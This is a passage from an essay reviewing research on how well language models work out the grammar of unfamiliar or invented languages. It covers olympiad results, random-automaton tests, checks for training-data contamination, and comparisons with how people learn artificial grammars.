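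Three graduate students in linguistics marked every answer on three points, with the majority deciding: which sound changes, what it changes into, and in what surroundings. GPT-4, Llama and o1 all scored about 0.68 on the first two points, where the prompt had narrowed the choice by listing the sounds. On the surroundings, o1 was right in 19 of the 30 problems (0.63), and no other model scored above 0.14. Beguš and colleagues suspect that o1's reasoning made the difference. This is plausible, since a solver has to check each candidate rule against 40 words and drop it if any word doesn't fit.

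Most of the 30 rules are of kinds found in many languages. German speakers, for example, pronounce the *d* at the end of *Hund* as a *t*. A few are rare or unnatural. One reverses the German rule by voicing consonants at the end of a word, so that *t* becomes *d*. o1 found that rule and another that doubles fricatives. Linguists seldom write about such rules, so Beguš and colleagues take its success as a hint of general analytical ability. The hint is small, because they list only four kinds of unnatural rule, and a model that can write a common rule in the notation can write its reverse just as easily.

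The task also called for the kind of analysis a linguist does. German children apply the rule about final consonants long before they can state it, and most adults never learn to state it. So o1's score shows that a model can analyse an unfamiliar set of words, but not whether it could pick up a rule the way a speaker does.

### The linguistics olympiads

Olympiad problems require solvers to work out more than one rule. The International Linguistics Olympiad, a yearly contest for secondary-school students, began in 2003 with 36 contestants from six countries and had 255 from 46 countries in 2026. Each problem contains everything needed to solve it, and the organisers pick languages that contestants are unlikely to know.

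Nearly all of these are real languages. *From Rosetta to Match-Up* (2026) counts 206 languages in 235 problems from the British olympiad, and only a few, such as Centauri and Arcutan, were made up for a single problem. The contest tests whether a solver can find the rules of an unfamiliar language, so it matters little whether anyone speaks it. But a real language has the same kind of grammar as other human languages, and models have read many descriptions of such grammars.

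In a "Rosetta Stone" problem, the solver gets sentences with their translations and has to translate new ones. In a matching problem, the translations are out of order, and the solver can often start by counting. One problem has three English phrases about combing, four about telling and one about seeing. Three of the foreign words contain *-khi-* and four contain *lod-*, so *-khi-* must mean "comb" and *lod-* must mean "tell". The remaining word, *tyoku*, must be about seeing.

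Earlier models did badly on such problems in most tests. The best model in *Linguini*, a collection of 894 questions from past international olympiads, answered 24 percent correctly. Majmudar and Filatova report in *Can LLMs Generate and Solve Linguistic Olympiad Puzzles?* that models including o1 beat human solvers on most types of puzzle, but not on puzzles about writing systems or little-studied languages. Little-studied languages matter most here because a model is least likely to know them already.

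*Can GPT-5 Pro win the gold medal on International Linguistics Olympiad (IOL)?* (yongzx, 2025) is a doctoral student's blog post about testing GPT-5 Pro, then OpenAI's most capable public model. The test used two parts of the 2025 team problem, which was about Camling, a language of Nepal. Without web access, the model got 8 of 98 items right. With web access it did very well, partly because it found the official solutions and checked its answers against them. The same model had fully solved three of the six problems from that year's mathematical olympiad, so it was not simply bad at hard contests. But this was one person's test of one problem, which was set for teams of four students and given to the model as screenshots.

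Sánchez, Berrada and colleagues (2026) ran a far more careful test in *The IOL-AI Challenge*. They had models attempt the five problems of the individual contest before the problems were published. Members of the official jury then marked the solutions with the schemes they used for the students, without knowing which system had written which solution. At least two jurors marked each solution, and they settled disagreements by discussion. The schemes give points for the rules as well as the answers, so a correct translation with no explanation does not get full marks.

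The jury marked five systems. Two were commercial models, Claude Opus 4.8 from Anthropic and Gemini 3.6 Flash from Google. The third combined four medium-sized open models. For each task, the researchers used whichever of the four answers was closest to the official solution, so the result is an upper limit on what those models could achieve together. The other two systems came from an open competition in which 46 teams submitted programs that had to finish within half an hour on one modest graphics processor. The table leaves out the weaker of these two, which scored 2.5.

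| Problem (20 points each) | Claude Opus 4.8 | Gemini 3.6 Flash | Four open models combined | Top competition entry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yup'ik: sounds and spelling | 18.5 | 13 | 4.5 | 0.8 |
| Yélî Dnye: colour words | 10.5 | 9 | 2.3 | 2.1 |
| Iquito: sentence structure | 15.5 | 15 | 4.5 | 0.5 |
| Sakurabiat: words for relatives | 19 | 13 | 3.5 | 2 |
| Komnzo: verb forms | 16 | 10.5 | 5.5 | 0.5 |
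| Total | 79.5 | 60.5 | 20.3 | 5.9 |

Claude's 79.5 points would have put it fourth among the 255 contestants, where the lowest gold medallist had 70. Gemini scored just above the silver threshold of 58.4. The combined open models fell well short of the 35.3 needed for an honourable mention and did worse than half of the students. Both competition entries would have been in the bottom 5 percent.

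The two olympiad tests differed in the problem, the format and the marking, so the 8 percent in one and the gold medal in the other a year later are not directly comparable. Other evidence still suggests a large improvement. In *Could language models win the International Linguistics Olympiad?*, Garnham and Shareghi tested previous-generation models on disguised olympiad puzzles. Their best result was 36.5 percent, from Gemini 2.5 Flash, even when they pooled up to 32 attempts and had the model write out the rules before answering.

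Another model might have scored higher than 79.5 in the summer of 2026. Sánchez and colleagues left out Anthropic's Fable 5 because it requires data retention. They scored OpenAI's GPT 5.6 Sol only with an automatic measure, on which it came slightly behind Gemini. Their probes suggest that the models' existing knowledge of the five languages helped them little.

### How the models' solutions differed from the students'

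According to the jurors, good contestants build one compact analysis that explains all the data. The models more often reasoned question by question, and their explanations sometimes contradicted each other. In the Yélî Dnye problem, Gemini first answered that the language forms words for objects by doubling colour words. For the last question, on how the colour words are formed, Gemini gave the official analysis, in which some colour words come from doubling and others from comparison. It could evidently find the right rule, but it had not used it in its earlier answers.

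The researchers caused part of this by putting each question to the model in a separate prompt, without its earlier explanations. A student working through a problem can refer back to all their notes. The set-up doesn't explain the jurors' other criticisms as easily.

Models made two mistakes on the problem about Komnzo, a language of New Guinea. Komnzo verbs combine several meaningful parts, one of which, *-a-*, appears in sentences about the more distant past. No model identified it as a separate part. More generally, the jurors noticed that the strongest models missed broad patterns that some students found. The models could also overcomplicate a simple fact. For example, the words *nznästh* and *zwäsath* share the stem *-s-*, "call", but Gemini took the stem to be *-näs-* and then had to invent a sound change to explain why the second word has no *n*.

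The weaker systems made cruder mistakes. Some made up data, such as a Yélî Dnye term for "completely black" that does not appear in the problem. One wrote that the Iquito verb "typically" follows the subject, when it does so in every sentence given. The jury wants solvers to state exactly what the data support, and "typically" suggests the solver hasn't checked.

The models resembled the students in other ways. They tended to fail the parts of a problem that few students solved, with a correlation of 0.57. They were also better at translating from Komnzo into English than from English into Komnzo. A solver can understand a Komnzo verb by knowing most of its pieces, but writing one requires every piece in the right order.

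Five problems are a small sample, and the jury saw only one set of answers from each model. Still, a score near the top of a field of 255 is hard to explain by luck, and the jurors marked the explanations as well as the answers. By the summer of 2026, the best models could work out much of the grammar of an unfamiliar human language from a page or two of examples.

### Strings without meanings

An olympiad contestant usually knows what the examples mean, but some experimenters give the learner only strings of words or letters and ask which other strings belong to the language.

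Bánréti and Hunyadi, in *Challenging AI*, tested OpenAI's o3 on an invented language with ten words and the ending *sze*. Five of the words, such as *vel* and *bür*, begin with a voiced consonant and have a front vowel, and they can only come first in a string. The other five, such as *táh* and *pur*, begin with a voiceless consonant and have a back vowel. They come later, each followed by *sze*, as in *veltáhszepursze*. The researchers gave o3 30 correct strings and then had it judge 500 new ones. It accepted all the correct strings and rejected all those missing a *sze*, but it rejected none of those in which a word like *bür* stood in a later position.

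People who had taken the same kind of test scored about 40 percent on these mistakes, which Bánréti and Hunyadi describe as the level of guessing. Tossing a coin would score 50 percent, and accepting every string without an obvious fault would score 0, so neither the people's score nor o3's is a sign that the learner had found the rule. The scores therefore don't support Bánréti and Hunyadi's suggestion that people are better than o3 at connecting sounds with positions. The people had also seen and heard 165 examples. o3's failure was more basic than missing a link between sounds and positions. It could have caught the mistakes just by keeping track of which words came first, because *bür* had never followed another word in the examples.

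Gupta, Sanders and Solar-Lezama (2025), in *Randomly Sampled Language Reasoning Problems Elucidate Limitations of In-Context Learning*, compared models with this sort of record-keeping. They chose languages at random from those that a finite automaton can define. A finite automaton is an imaginary machine with a few states. Each letter of a string moves it to another state or leaves it where it is, and the string belongs to the language if the machine ends in an accepting state. For example, a machine with two states can accept exactly those strings that have an even number of *a*'s. The experiments used automata with three states and an alphabet of three letters.

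In one task, a 1 follows each letter if the string up to that point belongs to the language, and a 0 follows it if not. With the even-number rule, the learner might see

a0b0c0a1b1c1a0a1b1b1c1c1a0a

and have to supply the last digit. The string contains six *a*'s, so the answer is 1. But there is a way to get it without counting. A 5-gram program takes the last four characters, *1a0a*, and looks for them earlier in the string. It finds them once, with a 1 after them, and answers 1. In the other task, the learner gets 30 complete strings of ten letters and the first five letters of a new one, and has to finish it so that it belongs to the language.

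Gupta and colleagues tested 25 models. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for some of these models and for several simple programs. Each model's score is from the better of two plain prompts.

| Learner | Last digit | Finishing a string |
|---|---|---|
| Search through every three-state automaton | 96.4 | 100.0 |
| 6-gram program | 93.5 | 91.7 |
| 4-gram program | 91.1 | 89.6 |
| 2-gram program | 74.5 | 83.3 |
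| Qwen 2.5 7B | 88.7 | 73.5 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 86.9 | 82.8 |
| GPT-5 | 83.6 | 77.9 |
| o3-mini | 74.7 | 81.1 |
| Constant answer / random string | 68.9 | 53.3 |

Every model did worse than the 4-gram program on both tasks. On the second task, none did better than a program that looks only at the preceding letter. Size did not help either, since a small open model got the best result for the last digit, ahead of GPT-5. Transformers trained specially on sequences like these learned them better than n-gram programs did, so the network design is not the obstacle. Gupta and colleagues conclude that language models have learned particular languages but "not a general theory of language".

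The newest model they tested was GPT-5, from August 2025. They used only 30 automata for it, so its scores have a margin of error of roughly four to six points. There seem to be no published results for later models.

### A language learned only by conversation

In *Talking with Oompa Loompas*, Swain, Krishnatray and colleagues (2025) wanted models to learn a language more as a child does, by using it. They invented a language called Tinkatongue and a simple program that accepts nothing else. The program opens with a sentence such as *banu tira lomo*. If the model replies with a valid sentence, the program returns *koro* and continues the conversation. If not, it returns *moko lira bani* and the attempt ends. The models had to complete three conversations.

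None of the three models completed even one within 100 replies. Over ten trials each, 1 percent of GPT-4o-mini's replies were valid sentences, compared with 6 percent for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 34 percent for Claude 3.5 Haiku. All three were small or fast models, not the best available in 2025. Here too, there seem to be no published results for newer models.

A stronger model might not do much better, because Tinkatongue has hardly any grammar to learn. Every sentence has three words of two syllables each, a rule given in the prompt. Beyond that, a sentence is valid only if it is on a fixed list of 100. The list uses 25 words, which could make more than 15,000 three-word strings, and no rule picks out the valid ones. A conversation is valid only if it is on another list, of 25. The models were told that consecutive sentences always share a word, but two of the 25 conversations break this rule.

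In one transcript, Gemini tried different orders and combinations of a few words until, on its 23rd try, it repeated the program's opening sentence exactly and got a *koro*. Swain and colleagues liken such behaviour to a baby's babbling and imitation. Trying combinations is also a sensible way to search a list that has no pattern. A child learning English can understand and produce sentences she has never heard, which nobody could do in Tinkatongue. The experiment also differs from childhood in that the program evaluates every reply, whereas parents rarely correct grammar.

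### Why the results differ so much

In a further comparison, which explains part of the spread, Gupta and colleagues gave models the same kind of last-digit problem but told them what sort of rule to look for. One prompt said that the digits came from an automaton with three states. Another presented the automaton as a puzzle about a house of three rooms with red or green walls, where each portal in a room always leads to the same place. GPT-5's score rose from 83.6 percent to 96.7 with the first prompt and 96.6 with the second, level with the exhaustive search. The score of o3-mini, a smaller reasoning model, rose from 74.7 percent to 86.1 with the first and 92.4 with the second. Models that do not reason by default did not improve noticeably.

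The examples therefore contained enough information, and GPT-5 was able to use it, but it had lacked a manageable set of candidate rules. There are 78,786 three-state automata, and if the rule must be one of these, 29 digits are nearly always enough to determine the next one. Without the hint, the learner has to allow for any pattern that a string of letters and digits could follow. The hint served as an inductive bias. GPT-5's success with the hint also weakens the claim that models have no general ability with languages, at least for reasoning models. On the harder task of finishing a string, however, the hint about automata lowered GPT-5's score, and even with the puzzle about rooms GPT-5 reached only 87.5 percent, below the 4-gram program.

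The phonology problems were fairly easy in this sense, because the prompt named the sounds and gave the form of the rule. GPT-4 and Llama had the same help as o1 and still failed on most of them, so a solver must also be able to test candidate rules against the data. Olympiad problems give no such hints, but they are written so that the examples determine the answers, and their rules are of kinds found in human languages. A model that has read about tense endings, doubled words and kinship systems will try those first. With a random automaton, the model has no reason to try one rule before another, and Tinkatongue has almost no rules to try.

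Some of the difference may be due to the age of the models. The gold-medal score comes from a 2026 model, while the models that failed on the automata, the *sze* language and Tinkatongue date from 2025 or earlier. GPT-5 also got fewer than half of the Camlang questions right with the whole grammar in its prompt. We won't know how much of the gap remains until someone runs the harder tests on current models.

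A model's gold medal at the olympiad can't show where children get their expectations about grammar, because the model had learned from human text what human grammars are like before it saw the first example.

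## Whether the training data gives the answers away

A model can do well on a language test by recalling something from its pretraining data rather than working out the answers. This contamination can come from four kinds of material, which undermine different conclusions.

The training data may include the test language itself. A model trained on Esperanto textbooks can translate Esperanto without using the grammar or examples in its prompt, so a good score shows that it can use Esperanto but not that it learned anything during the test. Experimenters can avoid this problem by inventing a language or disguising an existing one. They can also measure how well the model scores without the examples in the prompt.

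The problem is worse if a model has seen the test questions with their solutions, because a memorised answer is not evidence of any ability, not even of knowing the language. Researchers can avoid this by writing new questions and keeping them off the web until the models have answered them.

Pretraining data also include writing about linguistics. Textbooks describe the kinds of rules that languages have, and articles about Chomsky's argument quote "Is the man who is tall happy?" next to an ungrammatical version. This matters a great deal for claims about children, who learn without such texts, but hardly at all for an olympiad, since the students may read textbooks too. An experimenter can test sentences that no textbook quotes, or remove linguistics texts from the training data.

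Finally, every pretrained model has been trained on human languages. From English, Chinese and Spanish, it can learn to expect that words group into phrases, or that an ending may mark the plural. Such a model may still work out unfamiliar grammars well, but we can't conclude from this that a learner without those expectations would have done so, and only training from scratch removes them.

### Respelling known puzzles

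*LINGOLY* (Bean, Hellsten and colleagues, 2024) tested models on olympiad puzzles in more than 90 languages, most of which have little text online. To detect remembered answers, it compared each model's scores with and without the puzzles' examples. Nobody can work out the rules of a language without examples, so any answers a model still gets right come from knowledge, memory or luck. *Load-Bearing Context* (2026) describes a finer version of this control, which deletes single examples from a puzzle and records which questions depend on them. If a model still answers those questions correctly without the deleted examples, it probably didn't need the evidence in the puzzle.

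In *LINGOLY-TOO*, Khouja, Yang and colleagues (2026) respelled the foreign words in 82 problems from the British olympiad. They swapped the letters for one another, so the words looked unfamiliar but the steps to the solution stayed the same. They also called each language "Language X" and removed hints about where people speak it. The original problems and up to six respellings of each gave them 6,995 questions, and they counted only exact matches as correct.

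A Turkish ending makes a good example. The ending means "without", and its vowel depends on the last vowel of the word: *-siz* after *e* or *i*, *-suz* after *o* or *u*, *-süz* after *ö* or *ü*, and *-sız* after *a* or *ı*. Suppose a disguise turns *e* and *i* into *o* and *u*, and turns *o* and *u* into *a* and *ı*. Among the consonants, *s* becomes *t*, *t* becomes *v*, *v* becomes *z* and *z* becomes *s*. A puzzle with two examples and a question then looks like this:

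| Meaning | Turkish | Disguised |
|---|---|---|
| "house", "without a house" | *ev*, *evsiz* | *oz*, *oztus* |
| "salt", "without salt" | *tuz*, *tuzsuz* | *vıs*, *vıstıs* |
| "sound", "without sound" | *ses*, ? | *tot*, ? |

A model that knows Turkish can write *sessiz* without looking at the examples. In the disguised puzzle, it has to compare *oztus* with *vıstıs*, notice that the ending's vowel is *u* after *o* and *ı* after *ı*, and answer *tottus*.

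The disguise moves the vowels in pairs to keep similar sounds together. Turkish speakers pronounce the two vowels of a pair, such as *e* and *i*, with similar positions of the tongue and lips, so the vowel of the ending resembles the one before it. This is still true of *o* and *u* in *oztus*. If *e* had become *a* while *i* became *ü*, the pattern would look arbitrary, and a solver listening for similar sounds might never find it. Similarly, if a puzzle depends on *p*, *t* and *k* turning into *b*, *d* and *g*, each pair has to move together. This leaves 6 ways to arrange the letters, compared with 36 if the disguise only had to keep the two groups apart. Khouja and colleagues wrote a separate set of such rules for each problem by hand. They also left some words unchanged, such as the Taa word *bòkòsè*, which solvers could recognise as a borrowing of "box".

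The best models scored about 0.59 out of 1 on the original problems. GPT-5 scored highest on the respelled ones, with 0.48. It got 0.81 on the easiest level and no more than about 0.31 on the hardest. Scores fell most on well-known languages, by 0.59 on a Japanese problem and a Finnish one, and by 0.57 on an Italian one. On the two hardest levels, scores tended to fall more for languages with more speakers.

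Khouja and colleagues also removed the examples, as Bean and colleagues had done. Without them, GPT-4o got 8 percent of the answers right in the original spelling, but only 2 percent in the new spellings. For example, it could still translate "A doctor went to Wales" into Welsh.

Remembered solutions can't fully explain the fall, because scores also fell on five problems from 2025 that the olympiad had not yet published. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score went from 0.25 to 0.20 and GPT-4o's from 0.16 to 0.09. Either the models were using what they knew of the languages, or the respelled words were harder to work with for some other reason.

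### How much of the fall is lost knowledge

Khouja and colleagues tested the second possibility on people. They recruited 172 graduates who spoke only English and gave each one of six easy problems, half in the original spelling and half respelled. The languages included Kabyle and Amele, which the participants were very unlikely to know. The average score was still lower with the new spelling, at 16.0 percent compared with 21.7 percent for the original.

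This difference is small enough that it could be chance, and the problems were so hard that only half the participants beat random guessing. Taken at face value, though, it means that an odd spelling makes a puzzle harder even for someone who doesn't already know the language. On the same six problems, the scores of models that reason before answering fell about as much as people's did, while other models' scores fell more. Part of the 11-point drop in the best scores may therefore have nothing to do with knowledge of the language. But subtracting the human drop from the models' drop would be wrong, because none of the six languages is nearly as well documented as Japanese.

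A model might also do badly on respelled words because its tokenizer cuts them into unhelpful pieces. The researchers checked this by splitting the foreign words into single letters for one multilingual model, Aya 23. Its scores got worse with both spellings. This is only weak evidence against the tokenizer explanation, because the model never got more than 9 percent of the answers right.

GPT-5 was also inconsistent across spellings. If each question counts only in the spelling where GPT-5 did worst, its average drops from 0.48 to 0.29. Some drop is expected, because the lowest of several scores is usually below their average. Even so, a solver that had found the rule should be able to apply it in any of the spellings, and GPT-5 often couldn't.

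These results, for models from 2025 and earlier, show that scores on published puzzles about real languages overstated the models' reasoning ability, by an amount that depended heavily on the language. They do not show that the models relied only on memory, since a score of 0.48 on words no one had written before is far above what guessing would give.

The ciphers that Marmonier and colleagues applied to French and Latin hide the source language better, but they too leave the grammar unchanged. The word *oztus* looks odd but still follows the vowel rule of Turkish. A model that has learned from many languages that an ending can change its vowel to match the word will find that rule sooner than a model that has never encountered a similar one.

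### Problems that nobody had published

The surest way to keep models from relying on remembered solutions is to test them on problems that are still secret, as Sánchez and colleagues did with the 2026 international olympiad. Only the jury and the problem committee handled the problems in advance, and the programs teams submitted had to run without internet access.

They also ran the commercial models on questions from *Linguini*, the collection of past olympiad problems, whose solutions have been online for years. A model that had memorized those solutions should have done better on the old problems than on the new ones. On an automatic score that combines chrF with exact match, Claude Opus 4.8 got 43.7 on the old problems and 75.1 on the new ones. GPT 5.6 Sol got 51.5 and 52.2, and Gemini 3.6 Flash got 50.8 and 56.4. The comparison is rough because the two sets differ in difficulty and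 format, but it gives no sign that the models had memorized the published solutions.

Keeping the problems secret doesn't keep information about the languages out of the training data. All five languages have an article in the English Wikipedia, and the articles on Yup'ik and Yélî Dnye describe the grammar in some detail. Large collections of web text also include these two languages, with less than a megabyte of each. If this material had helped the models much, they should have done well on both. Yup'ik was among their best problems, but Yélî Dnye was their worst.

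Sánchez and colleagues then tested nine models directly on the languages. Of the multiple-choice questions, 33 were about facts, such as where people speak Komnzo or whether Iquito has tones, and another 40 required picking the real word out of four strings. Guessing would score 25 percent on both sets.

| Model | Facts (%) | Words (%) | Mean (%) | Score on the olympiad problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
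| Kimi K2.6 | 93.9 | 72.5 | 83.2 | 45.2 |
| GPT 5.6 Sol | 90.9 | 75.0 | 83.0 | 52.2 |
| Qwen 3.7 Max | 90.9 | 72.5 | 81.7 | 39.2 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 93.9 | 67.5 | 80.7 | 41.0 |
| Inkling | 84.8 | 60.0 | 72.4 | 34.1 |
| Nemotron 3 Ultra | 90.9 | 52.5 | 71.7 | 28.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 84.8 | 52.5 | 68.7 | 75.1 |
| MiniMax M3 | 75.8 | 42.5 | 59.1 | 10.6 |
| Command A+ | 72.7 | 37.5 | 55.1 | 19.4 |

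GPT 5.6 Sol scored higher than Claude Opus 4.8 on knowledge of the languages (83.0 percent against 68.7) but much lower on solving the problems (52.2 points against 75.1). Claude's lead in solving therefore did not come from better knowledge of the languages.

Sánchez and colleagues report only a weak correlation, 0.38, between knowledge of the languages and success across the nine models. Without Claude, the scores in the table correlate at about 0.93. Knowing the languages may help, or stronger models may just tend to both remember more of Wikipedia and reason better. The word questions also measure knowledge imperfectly. The choices for Iquito were *paapaaja*, *niieeani*, *paaaaajp* and *nat'rarkaq*, and a model could pick the first, which is correct, just because it looks the most like a word.

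Removing the language names and background notes is a more direct test, because it takes away cues that could help a model recall the language but leaves the puzzle unchanged. The researchers did this with seven models, running each three times. GPT 5.6 Sol's score fell by 5.6 points, Claude Opus 4.8's fell by 3.0 and DeepSeek V4 Pro's rose by 7.4, but none of the seven changes was distinguishable from noise.

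Only Yélî Dnye showed a reliable loss, averaging 5.8 points, probably because deleting the language's name also removed a clue from the puzzle. *Dnye* means "language", and one item asks for the meaning of *nkéli dnye*, "English language".

In their written reasoning, the open models tried to use outside knowledge. On the Sakurabiat problem about words for relatives, they brought up what they knew of kinship in the Tupian languages, the family Sakurabiat belongs to. On Yélî Dnye, they considered patterns from other languages of the region, although they were told in the problem that the language has no known relatives. Neither approach clearly affected their scores.

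### Klingon, Esperanto and other languages with a public

Many invented languages have websites, dictionaries and fan translations, so models have probably read some of this material. Jeong and colleagues assembled a collection of 21 such languages, which lets them compare what models have read with how well they translate.

Esperanto, Interlingua and most other languages intended for international use take their words from natural languages. Klingon, Quenya, Sindarin, Kotava and Láadan have invented vocabularies. When ten open models translated into English, they averaged 35.2 chrF++ points on the languages with borrowed words and 14.5 on those with invented words. When they translated from English, the averages were 21.3 and 9.2.

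Some of this advantage comes from the scoring, since a model that copies an Interlingua sentence unchanged already gets many of the letters right. Jeong and colleagues therefore subtracted the score that copying alone would get. The open models then scored 20.1 points translating into English for borrowed vocabulary and 4.5 for made-up vocabulary, so a real advantage remained. The two commercial models, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3 Flash, scored 33.8 for borrowed vocabulary and 31.1 for made-up vocabulary. They do almost as well without familiar words, presumably because they have learned a good deal of Klingon and Quenya from the web.

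Jeong and colleagues could check the training data of one model, OLMo-2, because its developers have made its pretraining text searchable. The researchers drew up to 10,000 runs of eight tokens from the sentences in each language and counted how often those runs occur in the pretraining text. Among the languages with borrowed vocabulary, OLMo-2 translated better when its training data contained more of the language, with correlations of 0.73 and 0.56 for the two directions of translation. Among the languages with made-up vocabulary, exposure made no visible difference.

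They conclude that models benefit from exposure to a language and from its resemblance to natural languages. But the second group is a poor basis for comparison, because it has only five languages and OLMo-2 can hardly translate them. OLMo-2's Klingon translation of "A woman is reading" begins with *nuqneH*, a greeting. GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3 Flash both gave the correct *laDtaH be'*. More exposure might also have helped OLMo-2, but too little to show in its scores.

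Counting overlaps works only if researchers can inspect the training text, and the companies behind the strongest models keep theirs secret. It also finds only exact matches, so it would miss a paraphrased solution or a grammar that describes a language without quoting the sentences in question.

The next experiment gave a model more exposure on purpose. Jeong and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3.5-9B separately on eight of the languages, using sentences paired with their English translations, and measured its progress. These are its scores for translating from English:

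| Language | Before training | After 16,384 tokens | After 1,048,576 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interlingua | 58.3 | 60.3 | 70.8 |
| Esperanto | 49.5 | 50.5 | 54.3 |
| Ido | 37.5 | 42.1 | 51.0 |
| Lingua Franca Nova | 30.3 | 45.9 | 64.2 |
| Toki Pona | 13.3 | 26.8 | 59.6 |
| Lojban | 9.0 | 8.2 | 43.5 |
| Quenya | 8.6 | 11.3 | 68.3 |
| Klingon | 7.9 | 8.9 | 56.5 |

The model's scores on Quenya and Klingon barely changed over the first 16,000 tokens, then rose steeply until both had passed its score on Esperanto. Jeong and colleagues also trained the model on Kotava, a third language with made-up words, and its scores followed much the same curve until the smaller supply of Kotava text ran out. Scores on the six other languages, which they class as having borrowed vocabulary, started higher on average and rose more evenly.

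Lojban doesn't fit this division. Its words come from natural languages, but its creators blended them beyond recognition, and its curve looks like Klingon's. Volapük, which was not part of the training experiment, also scored far below the other languages designed for international use. Its words are similarly hard to recognise; for example, its name combines *vol*, from "world", and *pük*, from "speak". The model's head start therefore seems to depend on whether it can recognise the words, wherever they came from.

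A model that scores 58 on Interlingua before any training on it has a head start, so an experimenter can't treat its later performance as learning from scratch. The same model starts at 8 on Klingon, so most of its later score there must come from the training. A million tokens is less than a child hears in a year, but every Klingon sentence came with a translation into a language the model already knew, and no infant gets that help.

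The scores mix vocabulary with grammar, so we can't tell from them how much of either the model learned. Single sentences can be more informative. Toki Pona has only about 130 words, so its speakers have to combine them to describe anything else. For "My hovercraft is full of eels", Qwen's first sentence was ungrammatical and contained the English word *eels*. After 262,144 tokens, it had learned to combine words as Toki Pona's speakers do, and it called the hovercraft *tomo tawa telo*, a house that moves on water, and used *kala linja*, a fish like a rope, for the eels.

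### Unusual grammars

Another way to keep a model from answering from memory is to combine features that exist in human languages but not in this combination, as the designers of Camlang did. Although the resulting language is new, each of its rules may be familiar from the training data. Taguchi and Sproat (2026), in *Creating ConLangs to Probe the Metalinguistic Grammatical Knowledge of LLMs*, found that it matters how common the features are.

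They specified nine grammars. Eight take their main features from real languages, among them Welsh, Turkish, Fijian and Mizo, a language of north-eastern India. The ninth, which they call "hard", puts the object before the subject and the verb at the end, and marks case with prefixes, which is a very rare combination. The models had to rewrite 45 English sentences to fit each grammar, one feature at a time. The words stayed English and the grammatical markers were labels such as PLUR for plural, so the models did not need to know or learn any other vocabulary.

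In the "hard" grammar, "The children played in the park" becomes *DEF-ABS-PLUR-child DEF-LOC-SING-park RECPAST-3PLABS-IND-play*. The labels on *child* mark it as definite, plural and in the case this grammar uses for the subject of a verb without an object. The labels on *play* include ones for the recent past and for agreement with "they". After seeing four worked examples, Gemini 2.5 Pro got this right except that it kept the English word "in" and added a label for the active voice. GPT-4o mini wrote "park the in played children the", with no labels.

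Taguchi and Sproat's main error score averages word-order mistakes and label mistakes, and 0 is perfect. Across the models, it was 28.26 for "welsh", the easiest grammar, and 85.21 for "hard".

Rarity is only one possible reason for that gap, because the "hard" grammar also requires many more labels per word, which gives a model more chances to make mistakes. Word order allows a fairer comparison. Taguchi and Sproat point out that rearranging an English sentence into object-verb-subject order, which few languages have, should be no harder than rearranging it into subject-object-verb order, which is very common. The models nevertheless made more mistakes with the rare orders. The correlation between rarity and mistakes was weak, at 0.29, but unlikely to be due to chance. Three models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, put every word in the right place in the "welsh" and "arabic" grammars, which use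 verb-subject-object order.

The models were from 2024 and 2025, and worked examples helped the better ones a lot. With them, Gemini 2.5 Pro's average error over all nine grammars fell from 54.2 to 14.7. A current model might make few mistakes even in the "hard" grammar. But if common patterns are easier for a model, it will have an advantage in any invented language that uses them. Changing the words, by respelling Turkish or inventing a vocabulary for Camlang, doesn't remove this advantage.

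Taguchi and Sproat suspect the cause is the training data, which contain few texts in languages with rare word orders and few grammars that describe them. They add that nobody outside the companies can know why the commercial models performed as they did. Some patterns may also be rare because they are hard to learn, for people and transformers alike. In that case, the models' preference would come partly from the network's inductive bias and would appear even without exposure to human languages. Tests on pretrained models can't separate these explanations, because all such models have already been exposed to human languages.

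### Sentences from the syntax textbooks

Linguists have argued about the sentence "Is the man who is tall happy?" in print for decades, so it is very likely in models' training data. No published study seems to measure directly whether this affects their test results. The closest evidence is probably Taguchi and Sproat's remarks on how many grammars of each type appear in a model's training data, but these are a conjecture about rule types and don't include a count of particular sentences.

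Researchers could study this directly with existing tools. Jeong and colleagues searched an open corpus for Esperanto and Klingon, and a similar search could look for the standard examples. Researchers could then compare a model's results on those examples with its results on new sentences of the same structure, such as "Is the nurse who is late angry?" Better results on the standard examples would suggest that the model had memorised them.

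Even if there were no gap, the explanations surrounding the examples would still be a problem. A linguistics article that quotes "Is the man who tall is happy?" usually marks it as ungrammatical and explains that English moves the auxiliary of the main clause. A model that has learned this rule from the article can apply it to a sentence about a nurse as easily as to one about a man. According to Chomsky's argument, children have to do without this information, so the model's success can't show that ordinary English sentences would have been enough to learn the rule.

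## How people learn invented languages

A pretrained model can use what it learned from human text when it is given an invented language. Adults in language experiments have a similar advantage, since they already speak at least one language and have often studied others. Their results are still a useful standard for models, because a model's failure to find a rule means little if people can't find it either.

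### Strings of letters

In the 1960s, linguists were writing grammars that looked too complex for an infant to learn. *Implicit Learning 50 Years On*, a history of the research that followed, describes two responses. Some researchers assumed that children are born with a universal grammar. Others studied how people learn much simpler grammars in the laboratory, an approach the history traces to a 1967 experiment by the American psychologist Arthur Reber.

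In Reber's method, participants study or memorise strings of letters that look arbitrary but come from a finite automaton of the kind described earlier. They are told only afterwards that the strings follow rules, and then judge which new strings follow the same rules. They typically get about 65 percent right, compared with 50 percent for guessing. Knowlton and Squire (1996) note that participants can apply the rules but can't describe them in much detail.

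Reber concluded that people unconsciously form an abstract representation of the grammar. A simpler explanation is that they remember which letters can stand next to each other. Suppose a participant studies *MVR*, *MTTVR* and *MVXVR*, then judges *MTVXVR* and *MTRVR*. Every pair of neighbouring letters in *MTVXVR* occurs in the three examples, but in *MTRVR* the pairs *TR* and *RV* are new. Someone who remembers only the pairs will accept the first string and reject the second without knowing the grammar as a whole.

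In *Synthetic grammar learning*, Perruchet and Pacteau (1990) tested this explanation. Some participants studied whole strings, while others studied only a list of the letter pairs in those strings. The two groups' judgements of new strings did not differ. In a later experiment, the pairs that participants could consciously recognise were enough to account for their scores. So a score of 65 percent isn't good evidence that anyone has learned a rule. A program that looks at a few neighbouring characters could do as well, and programs of that kind beat every language model on the random automata of Gupta and colleagues.

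The method also has little bearing on Chomsky's main example. Choosing the right auxiliary in "Is the man who is tall happy?" requires a speaker to treat one clause as nested inside another, and the automata in most of these experiments produce strings without such nesting. Rohrmeier, Fu and Dienes (2012), in *Implicit Learning of Recursive Context-Free Grammars*, criticize earlier work for the same reason. Their own experiments used grammars in which phrases contain other phrases and distant words depend on each other.

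### Christopher and Epun

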